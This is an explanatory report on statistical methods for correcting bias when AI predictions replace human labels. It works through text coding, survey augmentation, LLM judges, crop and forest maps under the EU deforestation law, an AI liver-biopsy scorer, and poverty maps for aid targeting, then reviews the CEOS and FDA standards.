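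The researcher next trains a second model to predict the human code from the language model's code and anything else known about the text. As in cross-prediction, each text gets its prediction from a version that was not trained on that text. DSL then gives every text a corrected value:

corrected value = g + (R / π)(Y − g)

Here g is the predicted code, Y is the human code, and π is the probability that the text is selected for human coding. R is 1 if a human coded the text and 0 otherwise, so a text that nobody coded keeps its predicted code.

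Suppose a model gives each of ten complaints a prediction of 0.9 for mentioning a billing error, but none of them mentions one. Staff read one complaint, and each had a one-in-ten chance of being selected. The nine unread complaints keep the value 0.9, and the one staff read gets 0.9 + 10 × (0 − 0.9) = −8.1. That value is meaningless as a description of the complaint, but the ten values add up to zero, which is the correct number of complaints in the group that mention a billing error.

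The researcher then runs the usual regression on the corrected values. DSL uses the same idea as PPI but corrects the value for each text instead of the final estimate. This lets it also handle errors that differ between groups. Its guarantee holds for large samples and doesn't depend on either model being accurate.

Egami and colleagues tested DSL on bills from the US Congress that trained coders had already sorted by topic. They estimated how the sponsor's party, chamber and ideology were related to whether a bill concerned the economy. In one version, only 10% of the bills were about the economy, so GPT-3's 90% accuracy was no better than always answering "no". Only DSL and the analysis that used just the human codes gave intervals with the right coverage. In another version, with equal numbers of bills about the economy and about other topics, DSL's typical error was 14% smaller than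 that of the analysis using just the human codes. Roughly a third more human coding would have reduced the error by the same amount.

They also estimated the share of texts in each category for 17 other datasets. The table shows five of them, each with 100 human codes. Bias and typical errors are in percentage points.

| Task | Model accuracy | Bias without correction | Coverage without correction | Coverage with DSL | Typical error, human codes only | Typical error, DSL |
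|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.0 | 1% | 96% | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.0 | 67% | 94% | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Figurative language | 64% | 5.5 | 41% | 94% | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Power | 61% | 26.6 | 0% | 95% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 36% | 9.8 | 17% | 94% | 3.7 | 3.6 |

DSL corrects the coverage for every task, but it noticeably improves precision only where the model is reasonably accurate. For the last two tasks, a researcher could have ignored the model and lost almost no precision.

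Baumann and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion when they repeated their hypothesis tests, giving each method between 25 and 1,000 human codes. Mixing human and model codes without a correction left the false positive rate at 30% or more. DSL reduced it considerably, and confidence-driven inference, a related method that assigns more human coding to texts where the model is likely to be wrong, brought it down to the intended 5% with only 100 human codes. But the corrected methods missed real effects far more often than the uncorrected mixture, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human codes, using those codes alone led to wrong conclusions least often, about 20% of the time on average.

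The comparison with the uncorrected mixture is somewhat misleading, because the mixture's intervals are too narrow, which leads it to find more real effects but also many false ones. The comparison with human codes alone is more troubling, since a correction is meant to improve on them. This result is consistent with Mani and colleagues' finding that a correction can lose precision when there are few labels and the model's output is weakly related to them. The two studies also used different measures: Egami and colleagues measured the size of errors, and Baumann and colleagues counted results classified as "significant" or "not significant". Together, the studies suggest using human codes alone by default and adding the model's codes only where a pilot sample shows a strong correlation between the two.

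DSL also requires that the whole collection of texts be available before coding starts, that the human codes be accurate, and that the coded text be the outcome of the regression, not an explanatory variable.

A correction also reduces what researchers can gain by trying different prompts. Corrected estimates from different prompts all estimate the same true value, so a better prompt mainly narrows the interval. But a researcher who computes 90 corrected estimates and reports the most striking one still misleads readers. One remedy is to commit to a model and prompt in advance. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) suggests committing to a model that doesn't exist yet, so that nobody can have tried it beforehand.

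### Predicting answers to surveys

Surveys are getting more expensive and fewer people respond, so some researchers hope to replace part of the sample with "synthetic respondents" generated by a language model. The model's answers often resemble human ones, but they tend to vary less than human answers do, can exaggerate differences between groups in line with stereotypes, and change depending on the prompt.

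Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested a more modest use, in which the predictions supplement real interviews. They used 37 opinion questions from the 2022 General Social Survey, which had 3,544 respondents, and 46 health questions from the 2017 National Health Interview Survey, which had about 78,000. Both surveys cover only a small part of the US population. The American Community Survey covers over three million people a year and records facts such as their age, education, occupation and income, but it doesn't ask these opinion and health questions.

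The researchers predicted everyone's answers from those shared facts and applied PPI, using the real answers in the smaller survey as reference labels. They compared conventional machine-learning models, trained on real answers, with language models given a profile and the question's wording.

For estimates of averages, the best conventional models increased the effective sample size by 12.2% for the health questions and 7.5% for the opinion questions. The best language models increased it by 2.6% and 2.8%, respectively. In the General Social Survey, a 7.5% increase is equivalent to about 270 extra interviews, and a 2.8% increase to about 100. Gains for regression coefficients were usually smaller, because a prediction that captures the overall level of an answer may contain little information about how the answer varies with education once age and sex are held constant.

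The gains are small because demographic facts don't predict most answers well. An R² of 0.10 adds only about 11% to the effective sample size. The gains were larger for questions closely tied to a person's circumstances, at around 35% for self-rated health and for physical limitations, and over 20% for home ownership. Richer information would help more than a better model, but that gain may be limited too. Wei and Zhu cite a competition in which 160 teams used thousands of facts about children's earlier years to predict how their lives would turn out. The best R² for any outcome was about 0.23, which would add 30% to the effective sample size.

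Language models were most useful for questions with little or no past data. For self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers. A conventional model reached 0.33 after training on 100 real answers and 0.46 after training on 1,000. For a new question, the language model therefore predicts as well as a conventional model trained on several hundred answers, but it loses this advantage as more real answers are collected. Wei and Zhu's formula gives the predictions full weight, so tuning that weight might have increased the gains from badly scaled predictions.

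PPI requires both samples to represent the same population. If people who distrust institutions refuse to take part in the small survey, their absence biases the corrected average. That average can also be unreliable for small subgroups, where survey researchers most need extra precision.

### AI systems graded by AI judges

AI developers face the same measurement problem when they test a new model. Ideally, experts would grade its responses to measure how often it answers correctly or refuses a dangerous request. Expert grading is slow and expensive, so developers often use another model as the judge. The expert's verdict is the reference label, the judge's verdict is the model output, and the new model's true score is the target quantity. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluations either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough fixes.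 It proposes estimating the score together with the judge's two error rates, which the Rogan–Gladen correction also uses.

A judge's errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a developer uses its answers as the answer key. Models A and B both get those 80 questions right. Model A also gets 5 of the other 20 right, for a true score of 85, while Model B gets 15 of them right, for a true score of 95. On those 20 questions, the key counts correct answers as wrong and wrong answers as correct, so Model A scores 95 and Model B scores 85.

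Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal always happens when questions have two possible answers and the models correctly answer every question the judge does. They found a milder version in practice. The order of the top ten models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed considerably when Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, supplied the answer key.

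High agreement with experts, which developers often cite in defense of a judge, does not guarantee that the judge ranks models correctly. A judge with 90% agreement can still be biased by up to ten points in either direction, and the bias can differ from one model to the next. Two models would therefore have to be more than 20 points apart to guarantee a correct ranking. Leading models are often only a point or two apart, so the same guarantee for them would require agreement above 99%.

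Prediction-powered inference (PPI) can remove the bias of a language model judge by using a random sample of expert verdicts. However, Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge is no more accurate at grading than the tested model is at the task, no unbiased method can cut the number of expert verdicts needed for a given precision by more than half.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge grades 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly. At best, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and also 100 right ones, so an expert still has to find out which half of the rejections are mistaken. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the expert's is then 0.44, and combining 500 expert verdicts with the judge's gives an estimate of the model's accuracy as precise as 900 expert verdicts alone. If the judge instead accepts 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right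 ones, it gives the model the correct overall score, but the squared correlation falls to 0.20 and the 500 expert verdicts are equivalent to only about 620.

In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' replies, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little. The models tested are now old, but the limit is a theorem, so it also applies to the newest model and whatever judge is available for it.

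The limit applies only when grading is as hard as the task, and grading is often easier. If the judge makes a fifth as many mistakes as the tested model, for example because checking an answer is easier than finding it, the maximum gain rises from a factor of two to a factor of ten. Judges can therefore save a lot of expert work on older or cheaper models and on answers that are easy to check. They save the least on new models that may be better than any available judge, which are the models developers most need help evaluating.

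### Correcting many tasks at once

Evaluations usually involve more than one score. An auditor may want separate results for dozens of prompts, user groups or models, but can afford only a few human labels for each. Emmenegger and colleagues faced this problem when testing whether chatbots changed their answers about the 2024 US presidential election after users mentioned their race or party. They compared three models' answers to 186 questions, which gave 72 separate comparisons. The study had 14,400 human ratings, but with five ratings per pair of answers, each comparison had only 40 labeled pairs.

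If the judge's errors differ between comparisons, a single rectifier for all 72 would fail, as it would in a policy study. The researchers instead used 71 comparisons to learn how the judge's scores translate into human ratings. They applied that translation to the remaining comparison's scores, then corrected the results using only that comparison's 40 labels. If the translation is poor, the estimate is less precise but still essentially unbiased.

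Emmenegger and colleagues prove that, with many labels, this method improves on tuned PPI only if the relationship between the judge's scores and human ratings is curved. If human ratings were always half the judge's score plus a constant, for example, the weight λ would already account for the relationship. In their data the relationship was curved, and the method gave narrower intervals than standard PPI.

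They left λ at 1 for the human ratings because tuning it on so few labels had made intervals too narrow in an earlier test. That test is also the only evidence on coverage, since nobody knows the true averages for the human ratings. The test used GPT-5-mini's scores as the truth and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and two language models may well differ from each other in simpler ways than either differs from people.

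## Government use for national totals and single cases

Governments use AI-derived data products for decisions about national totals and about single cases. A statistics office may want the total area of corn in a country, while an inspector wants to know whether one farm was forest in 2020. A reference sample can correct the total, but it can't show whether a model misclassified one plot, patient or village.

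In the clearing example, 20 of the 100 sample points on land mapped as cleared were false detections, and those points helped correct the total from 5,000 to 7,800 hectares. Suppose an inspector accuses a landowner whose plot lies in a mapped clearing but was not in the sample. The inspector knows that about one in five such accusations would be wrong. A larger sample would make that figure more precise, but the figure would be the same for guilty and innocent landowners, so someone has to look at the plot to tell them apart.

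### Crop statistics

The US Department of Agriculture has mapped crops from satellite images since 1997. Its Cropland Data Layer shows more than 100 kinds of land cover across the 48 contiguous states. Zhang, Kerner and colleagues, in *Remote sensing for crop mapping*, put its accuracy at 85% to 95% for major crops.

The department bases its official acreage figures on surveys of farmers, not on pixel counts, and uses the layer to make the survey estimates more precise. In sampled areas of land, statisticians compare the acreage farmers report with the acreage the layer shows, then apply that relationship to the layer's total for the state. If farmers reported 105 acres of corn for every 100 acres on the layer, and the layer showed 10 million acres in the state, a simple version of the correction would give 10.5 million. The department warns outside users that pixel counts give biased acreages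 and refers them to the official figures.

Re-estimating the relationship between map and survey each year also protects the official series from changes in the map. According to Zhang and colleagues, the department classified crops with decision-tree software from 2007 to 2023 and switched to Google's Earth Engine platform for the 2024 map.

The map may be less accurate than published on fields that farmers haven't reported to the government. The reference labels come from the Farm Service Agency, to which farmers report their fields when they take part in federal programs. These records are extensive, but they aren't a probability sample of all cropland. Canada's equivalent map, which is about 85% accurate, relies partly on records from crop insurers, so it may have the same limitation.

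### Machine learning in official surveys

A national statistics office publishes hundreds of figures from one survey, and they must be consistent. If the office used a different model for each figure, regional unemployment totals might not add up to the national one. Offices therefore usually give each respondent a single weight, the number of people that respondent represents, and use it for every estimate.

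Ferreira (2025), in *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics*, examines how to bring machine learning into this system. He starts from the difference estimator, which requires a model trained on separate data. An office rarely has a good one. If it trains the model on the survey itself, the estimate is only approximately unbiased, though the bias shrinks as the sample grows.

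His model is a regression tree, which splits people into groups by characteristics such as age and education so that members of each group have similar outcomes. The office knows from a census or register how many people each group contains. If a group has 200,000 members but its respondents' weights add up to 190,000, the office multiplies each of those weights by 200/190. This is post-stratification with groups that an algorithm chose. The new weights don't depend on which outcome the office is estimating, so it can use them for every outcome.

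A tree fitted to the whole country may do little to correct the estimate for a single region. Suppose a region has 100,000 people of working age, of whom 20,000 are graduates. If 90% of graduates and 60% of the others have jobs, 66,000 people are employed. By chance, the survey reached too many graduates there, and their weights add up to 30,000, so the regional estimate is 69,000. If the survey reached the right number of graduates nationally, the national tree does not change the weights, and the regional error remains. A tree fitted to the region's own respondents can reduce the graduates' total weight to 20,000, which corrects the estimate to 66,000.

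Ferreira shows that the regional weights can also be used for national totals, usually with only a small loss of precision. But the region needs enough respondents to fit a stable tree, and a tree with too many small groups makes estimates less precise. This limits how local an office's figures can be, since a region with 2,000 respondents can support its own correction but a village with three respondents can't.

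### Forest emissions and carbon credits

Countries report emissions from deforestation using guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The basic calculation multiplies the area cleared by the carbon dioxide released per hectare. Countries are expected to avoid bias and to reduce uncertainties as far as practicable. The Global Forest Observations Initiative, an international partnership that advises countries on forest monitoring, recommends estimating the cleared area with the sample-based estimators described earlier.

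If clearing releases 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare, emissions from the 7,800 hectares in the clearing example total 3.9 million tonnes. The pixel count would give 2.5 million tonnes.

Carbon credits are harder because they pay for a reduction, which is the difference between two uncertain estimates. Suppose the same country later estimates that annual clearing has fallen to 5,800 hectares, and both estimates have margins of about 1,870 hectares. The reduction is 2,000 hectares, but if the two samples are independent, its margin is about 2,640. Clearing seems to have fallen by a quarter, but the data are also compatible with no fall. Crediting programs respond by withholding some credits. TREES, a standard for national and regional forest programs, makes a larger deduction when the confidence interval is wider, which gives governments a financial reason to pay for more reference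 labels.

Estimates of the carbon released per hectare can be biased too. Maps of biomass, the weight of living trees, commonly show too much in sparse forest and too little in dense forest, as Zachmann, Diaz and colleagues (2026) describe in *Integrating national forest inventory, airborne lidar, and satellite imagery for wall-to-wall mapping*. These errors might cancel in a national average, but they won't in an emissions account if the clearing happens mostly in dense forest. If a map shows 240 tonnes of biomass per hectare where the true figure is 300, it understates the emissions from clearing that forest by 20%.

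Zachmann and colleagues built a model that reduces this problem in the United States, but such a model is hard for outsiders to check because the US Forest Service does not publish the exact locations of its systematic, nationwide network of inventory plots. The team could train the model on measurements from these plots but could not compare the map with them place by place. The field plots for which the team had reliable locations came from public agencies in Oregon and Washington, and 4,538 of them were suitable for validation. The Forest Service could compare the map with its own plots nationwide, so it is better placed than most map makers to correct a total.

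### Forest maps under the EU deforestation law

Companies that import or sell goods covered by the EU Deforestation Regulation, such as cocoa and coffee, must show that the goods were not produced on land deforested after December 31, 2020, and must give the coordinates of every plot where they were produced. The European Commission says the rules apply to large and medium-sized companies from December 30, 2026, and to most micro and small companies from June 30, 2027. Small companies already covered by the older EU Timber Regulation must meet the December 2026 date.

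To help with the checks, the Commission's Joint Research Centre produced a map of the world's forests in 2020. A plot that was forest on this map and now grows coffee looks like a case of deforestation. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions Implementation of the EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026) says that the map is optional and not legally binding, and that companies and inspectors may use others. A plot's classification on the map does not automatically determine whether it complies with the law. Random checks will include plots mapped as non-forest, since global and national maps have, in the document's words, "unknown accuracy at local scale".

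Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues (2026), in *GFC2020*, had experts label about 21,750 sample units for the second version of the map and estimated its overall accuracy at 91.5%. But 18% of the land mapped as forest was not forest (24.6% in Africa), and the map missed 8.2% of true forest worldwide (25% in Oceania). Counting the map's pixels gives 4,562 million hectares of forest, whereas the sample gives 4,021 million, plus or minus 83 million.

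A third version followed in late 2025. Its overall accuracy is above 92%, and Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues (2026) report in *Methodology, Accuracy Assessment and Comparison* that its total forest area closely matches the figure in the FAO's latest global assessment. This is an improvement for anyone who needs the total, but it doesn't help a farmer whose plot is still misclassified.

Farms with trees are especially difficult to map. The law's definition of forest excludes land used for farming, even where coffee or cocoa grows under tall trees. Satellite images show the canopy but not the crop beneath it, and Bourgoin and colleagues explain that a shaded farm can look like degraded forest. They built the map from 35 existing datasets, starting with all land with tree cover and removing areas that other datasets identified as farms, towns or low vegetation. They removed 578 million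 hectares in total, only about 2.5 million of them based on data on agroforestry (growing crops among trees).

The second version wrongly showed forest on about 20% of the sample units with farm trees, with a cluster of errors in Cameroon. Bourgoin and colleagues call this satisfactory given how ambiguous such land is. That seems fair for a global map, but the same rate has harsher consequences in enforcement. Suppose 1,000 farmers grow shaded coffee, and 20 of them planted it on land that was forest at the end of 2020. If the map correctly shows forest on about 18 of those 20 plots and wrongly shows it on 20% of the other 980 farms, 214 farmers come under suspicion, and 196 of them (92%) have done nothing wrong. The true proportion could be quite different, because the 20% is a share of sample units and not a proper estimate for all farms. But false alarms will outnumber real cases wherever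 recent clearing is rare.

Small farms next to forest face a further risk. The map's error rate was highest, at 43%, for sample units in the category "trees inside forest", many of which were on patches of other land close to or surrounded by forest. For plots under four hectares, a company may submit a single point instead of an outline. If that point is slightly off, it can land on forest the farmer never touched. An outline takes more work but makes such a mistake easier to spot.

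When the map wrongly shows an old farm as forest, the importer pays for the investigation, and the farmer may lose the sale. Importers have a strong reason to be cautious, because a shipment that mixes beans from several hundred plots is illegal if even one of those plots was deforested. Even if the map wrongly flagged only 1% of farms, and the errors were independent, a shipment from 300 farms would have a 95% chance of including at least one wrongly flagged farm. The importer can investigate each alarm or stop buying from farmers whose plots look doubtful. Nobody will know how often importers drop these farmers until the law has been in force for some time.

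When the map misses a forest, the harm falls mainly on the people and wildlife that depended on it, on the climate, and on farmers who obeyed the rules and now compete with someone who didn't. The importer also carries some risk, because it is responsible for the goods whatever the map shows. EU countries must set the maximum fine for a company at no less than 4% of its annual turnover in the EU.

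Importers have better recourse than farmers. Authorities that suspect a high risk can suspend a sale for three working days, or 72 hours for perishable goods, and extend the suspension three days at a time while they investigate. The importer can respond with other maps, aerial photographs, or field photographs that record the date and location. A farmer outside the EU usually has no direct duties under the law, though the European Commission notes that buyers may ask for plot locations. The farmer would therefore normally depend on the buyer to present the evidence. The map makers use local feedback to improve later versions, but a correction next year would come too late to help the farmer sell this year's harvest.

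Checking several maps helps only if they make different mistakes. *Assessing the Suitability of Available Global Forest Maps as Reference Tools* (2025), which evaluated 21 global datasets for use under the law, describes verification by map as technically limited and uncertain. If every map confuses shaded coffee with forest, their agreement is not evidence that a coffee farm is forest. A dated photograph of the coffee bushes would be much stronger evidence of what was there.

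### An AI reader of liver biopsies

Drug trials for MASH, a severe form of fatty liver disease, depend on how pathologists score small samples of liver tissue. They give 0 to 3 points for fat, 0 to 3 for inflammation and 0 to 2 for ballooning (swollen cells). They also grade scarring from 0 to 4. Pathologists often disagree, especially about inflammation and ballooning, and training has not solved the problem. The company PathAI developed AIM-NASH, a tool that proposes the scores from digital images of the tissue.

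The European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted AIM-NASH for use in drug trials in February 2025. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) requires one pathologist to check that the sample is usable, look for anything else of note, and accept or reject each score. Trial sponsors may use the resulting scores to select patients and to judge whether the drug worked. In December 2025, AIM-NASH became the first AI tool that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had qualified for drug development. The FDA (2025) likewise holds pathologists fully responsible for the final reading.

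Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool in fatty liver* (2025) describes a tool trained on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, on over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials. PathAI then trained the tool's scoring part on scores from 10 expert liver pathologists. In the validation studies, two pathologists usually decided the reference label and a third settled disagreements, as is common in trials. The company tested the algorithm both alone and with a pathologist reviewing its scores, as it would be used in practice.

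The main analysis compared the tool's agreement with the panel to that of individual pathologists working without the tool. Agreement was measured by weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and treats a two-grade error as twice as serious as a one-grade error. For fat and scarring, the tool was non-inferior, meaning it was not worse than individual pathologists by more than a margin set in advance. For inflammation and ballooning, the EMA concluded that the tool was better. The FDA's summary is more restrained and describes readings with the tool as similar to those of individual pathologists when compared with expert consensus.

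This is good evidence that the tool can replace some human variability, but weaker evidence that its scores are correct, because agreement with a panel can't reveal mistakes the tool learned from similar experts.

Variability also weakens a trial, because errors in a yes-or-no outcome shrink the apparent effect, as they can for forest loss. If readers recognize 80% of the improvements and wrongly report improvement in 10% of the other patients, a true benefit of 20 percentage points looks like 14, and the sponsor needs a larger trial to detect it. Published re-analyses of finished trials partly reassured the EMA, which considered that the tool made their results clearer without introducing bias.

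A sponsor could correct such an average by having a panel read a random sample of biopsies from each treatment group. That would not help a volunteer whom the trial had already turned away because of a wrong score. The costs of an error therefore depend on when it happens:

| Error | What happens | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score too high at enrollment | The trial admits a patient who does not have the required level of disease | The patient, who faces side effects with less to gain, and the sponsor, because such patients can blur the result |
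| Score too low at enrollment | The trial turns away an eligible patient | The patient, who loses a chance of treatment, and the sponsor, who must find someone else |
| False improvement in treated patients | The drug looks better than it is | Future patients and those who pay for their treatment |
| Missed improvement in treated patients | The drug looks worse than it is | The sponsor, and future patients if a useful drug fails |

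The main recourse is that the pathologist can reject a score before anyone acts on it. This is a much stronger safeguard than a later appeal, provided the pathologist actually examines the tissue. But one pathologist with the tool can replace several independent readers, so if that person accepts a wrong score, there may be nobody else to notice.

The EMA's approval covers only the current version of the tool, which PathAI has locked against further training, and only images from one model of scanner. A major change to the tool may require a new qualification. If a company used the tool in a drug's main trials, it must document even minor changes when it applies to sell the drug. These conditions guard against the breaks that an unannounced update can cause in a data series.

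### Poverty maps and aid

Aid programs often have to choose among thousands of villages that nobody has surveyed recently. The satellite wealth maps described earlier seem well suited to this, and programs have already used similar predictions from mobile phone data to target humanitarian aid nationally. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (*Beyond Point Predictions*, 2026) tested how much a program can rely on such a map for a single place. They used surveys of about 70,000 villages and urban neighborhoods in 38 African countries and scored average household wealth from 0 to 100 by what people owned.

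Their model had an R² of 0.75, which is close to the best published results. But the standard deviation of its errors is half the standard deviation of wealth. Halving the errors again would require an R² of about 0.94.

The team therefore gave each village a prediction interval, a range meant to contain that village's true wealth. The confidence intervals for totals and averages in earlier sections narrow as the sample grows, but a prediction interval has to allow for how much individual villages differ from their predictions, which a larger sample doesn't reduce.

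The model first predicts a low value and a high value for each village's wealth, with a 5% chance that the true value is below the low one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. Those chances are only the model's estimates, so conformal prediction adjusts the range using surveyed villages that were not used in training. If there are 99 of these villages, the analyst records how far each one's true wealth lies outside its predicted range, using a negative number if it lies inside, and ranks these numbers from smallest to largest. If the 90th is 3 points, the analyst extends every range by 3 points at each end, so a range of 20 to 44 becomes 17 to 47.

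This works because, if a new village comes from the same population as the 99, its miss is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The miss therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, in which case the wider range contains the village's true wealth. This holds however poor the model is, but a poor model's ranges will be very wide.

In this study, half of the 90% intervals were wider than 28.7 points. An interval of that width centered on the average village runs from 18.1 to 46.8 and covers about 40% of the villages in the data. Households at the lower end have basic floors and few possessions, while those at the upper end have televisions and refrigerators. An official would learn very little about such a village from the map.

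Even the 90% is an average over villages and does not apply to each one. Suppose the intervals contain the truth 99% of the time for the half of villages that are rural and 81% of the time for the half on the edges of cities. The overall rate is 90%, but an official dealing with a village near a city is relying on an interval that misses the truth 19% of the time, almost twice the expected 10%. Calibrating the two groups separately would fix this problem if each had enough surveyed villages, but each rate would still be an average over a group, and differences within the group would remain.

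The guarantee also does not hold if the new villages differ from the surveyed ones in ways that affect the errors. Intervals calibrated in one country may fail in another, or in the same country after a drought. Pettersson and colleagues recommend having a small, recent survey in each region where a program uses the map, and repeating it as conditions change.

For aid decisions, an official mostly needs to know whether a village is below a poverty line. The team developed conformalized thresholding, a version of conformal prediction, for this question. It calibrates separately on villages below and above the line so that the program can limit each kind of mistake. It gives no answer when the evidence is unclear. The table shows the results for a line at 20 points and a 5% limit on each kind of mistake.

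| Method | Villages below the line wrongly placed above it | Villages above the line wrongly placed below it | Villages that get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best prediction | 20.1% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Model's own intervals | 2.7% | 0.4% | 46.5% |
| Standard conformal intervals | 0.9% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Conformalized thresholding | 5.0% | 5.0% | 69.3% |

A program that used the single best prediction would wrongly exclude one in five poor villages, probably in part because of shrinkage toward the mean. The new method cuts this rate to one in twenty, but gives no answer for nearly a third of villages.

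Pettersson and colleagues propose a procedure called SAFE, in which a program gives nothing to villages clearly above the line, gives aid immediately to villages clearly below it, and surveys the rest before deciding. They simulated SAFE in 17 countries, each time using a model trained without data from that country. On average, it delivered more aid per eligible village than either surveying every village or giving every village the same amount.

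The size of that advantage depends on the assumed budget, which equals the cost of surveying every village in the country, so a program that surveyed everyone would have nothing left to give. With a budget ten times as large, surveying everyone would use only a tenth of it, and SAFE could deliver at most about 11% more. The map is therefore most valuable to programs whose budgets are small compared with the cost of finding the poor.

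If the map overestimates a poor village's wealth, that village misses out on aid, and its people may never learn that a model was involved. If it underestimates a better-off village's wealth, all the other recipients get slightly less. SAFE treats the first error as more serious and lets the program cap its rate, but the cap applies to the country as a whole. A program that excludes 5% of eligible villages could meet it even if most of those villages belonged to one district or one ethnic group. Aid is also allocated by village, so a poor household in a richer village gets nothing even when the map is right.

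The follow-up survey lets the program check unclear cases fairly before it decides. It doesn't help a poor village that the model places above the line with high confidence, because the program has no reason to survey it. Such a village would need a way to request a survey, and the program would have to reserve money for these requests. If 10,000 villages were eligible and the cap was 5%, up to about 500 of them could have a valid complaint.

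## Standards for correction, auditing and disclosure

Few of the corrections and checks described so far are compulsory. People who publish forest maps or machine-coded texts can usually choose whether to draw a reference sample and whether to share it. Several organizations have written standards for such products or for the models that produce them. These standards have different requirements, and most have no legal force.

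### Map validation under the CEOS protocol

The CEOS protocol is the most detailed of these standards for maps. In it, Tyukavina and colleagues grade the evidence for a map's accuracy in four stages.

| Stage | What the map's makers have done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Compared the map with some reference labels, which may be few, need not be a probability sample and may not cover the whole period |
| 2 | Used a probability sample for the whole period, typically of more than 30 units, and published the method and results in a peer-reviewed journal |
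| 3 | Done all this according to accepted good practice, with a margin of error for each accuracy figure |
| 4 | Repeated the assessment whenever they changed the map or added years to it |

A map doesn't have to pass through the stages in order. The protocol recommends stage 3 for every new global map and stage 4 for maps that receive updates. It describes a map with no accuracy assessment as a prototype or an untested hypothesis that people should not use as a source of information.

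Map makers should spend at least 30% of the project's budget on assessing accuracy, and plan that work before they start mapping. They should publish the reference label for every sample unit, along with the imagery or field data behind it. Three reporting tables list the details they should give about how they drew, labeled and analyzed the sample. They should report every departure from the plan, such as points a field team could not reach.

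Tyukavina and colleagues reviewed twelve global land cover maps to see how far map makers comply. All twelve maps had at least a partial accuracy assessment, but only three had fully public reference data. A fourth had partly public data, and for a fifth the reviewers could not be sure which dataset the makers had used. Only two maps had a fully updated assessment, and neither had public reference data.

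Even the three maps with public data had gaps. One used labels compiled from existing datasets instead of a probability sample, and another lacked a clear explanation of its sampling. The third, a University of Maryland map of 2019, had a well-described assessment and public labels, but it covers only one year, so nobody has tested whether its makers would keep the assessment up to date. The twelve maps are not a random sample of all maps, but they include some of the best known.

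The review also suggests that users shouldn't rely on the stage alone. It places the map with compiled labels at stage 3, although the protocol requires a probability sample for both stages 2 and 3. Stage 3 doesn't guarantee public labels either. A high stage therefore means that the producer has checked the map, but not that a user can repeat the check or correct a regression.

CEOS can't compel anyone to follow the protocol. It keeps a public list of maps that have reached at least stage 2, and it relies on journals, which usually expect that stage before they publish a map. The Global Climate Observing System, which sets requirements for climate data, also requires an independent accuracy assessment for any land cover product that it counts as an essential climate variable. A company can release a map on its own website without going through a journal or being on the list. Tyukavina and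 colleagues worry that AI makes such maps much easier to produce, and that sellers will promote them because they look good.

Cheaper mapping also weakens the case for the 30% rule. Suppose a team spends $700,000 on making a map and $300,000 on checking it. At $50 per label, it can afford 6,000 labels. If better software cuts the cost of mapping to $70,000, the rule requires only $30,000 of checking, or 600 labels. But the number of labels needed for a given margin of error hasn't changed. The protocol's separate instruction to calculate sample size from the desired precision is the better rule. The budget share is useful mainly for warning funders that checking a map is a large part of the job.

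### Drug decisions and official statistics

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its seven steps start from the decision that the model will inform. The company defines the question, defines the model's role in answering it and assesses the risk. It then plans how to show that the model is credible in that role, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

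Risk depends on two ratings. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the draft's hypothetical examples, a company uses only a model to decide which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high.

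In the other case, a model examines images of every vial of an injectable drug to check whether it contains the right volume. The wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence of a wrong decision is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample of vials from each batch. The FDA therefore rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

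The sample of vials is effectively a reference sample, and lowering the risk rating gives companies a reason to collect one. But the lower rating may be too generous. Suppose 50 vials in a batch of 10,000 are underfilled and the model misses them all. A random sample of 50 vials would include none of them about 78% of the time. Such a sample can show that the batch is broadly right, but it provides little evidence of whether the model can find rare bad vials, which is the reason for inspecting every vial.

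The FDA may ask for more evidence when a model poses more risk, from very little for some low-risk models to full details of inputs, design and training data for a high-risk one. Companies would give these details to the agency, whereas the CEOS protocol calls for map makers to publish theirs. A regulator can demand commercially sensitive information that a company would not publish, but outside researchers can't use that information to correct errors.

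The draft is not binding, and each page carries the words "Not for Implementation". FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, the web page of the agency's drug center, still called it a draft in mid-2026, and so did a vendor's guide, IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), when its publisher updated it in October. In January 2026 the FDA (2026) and the EMA released ten shared principles for using AI to generate evidence about drugs, which developers can consider but need not follow. More is on the way, since the drug center has added AI to the topics on which it plans to issue guidance, according to RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*. (Under a recent executive order, the FDA (2026) now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence", so the final version may have a different title.)

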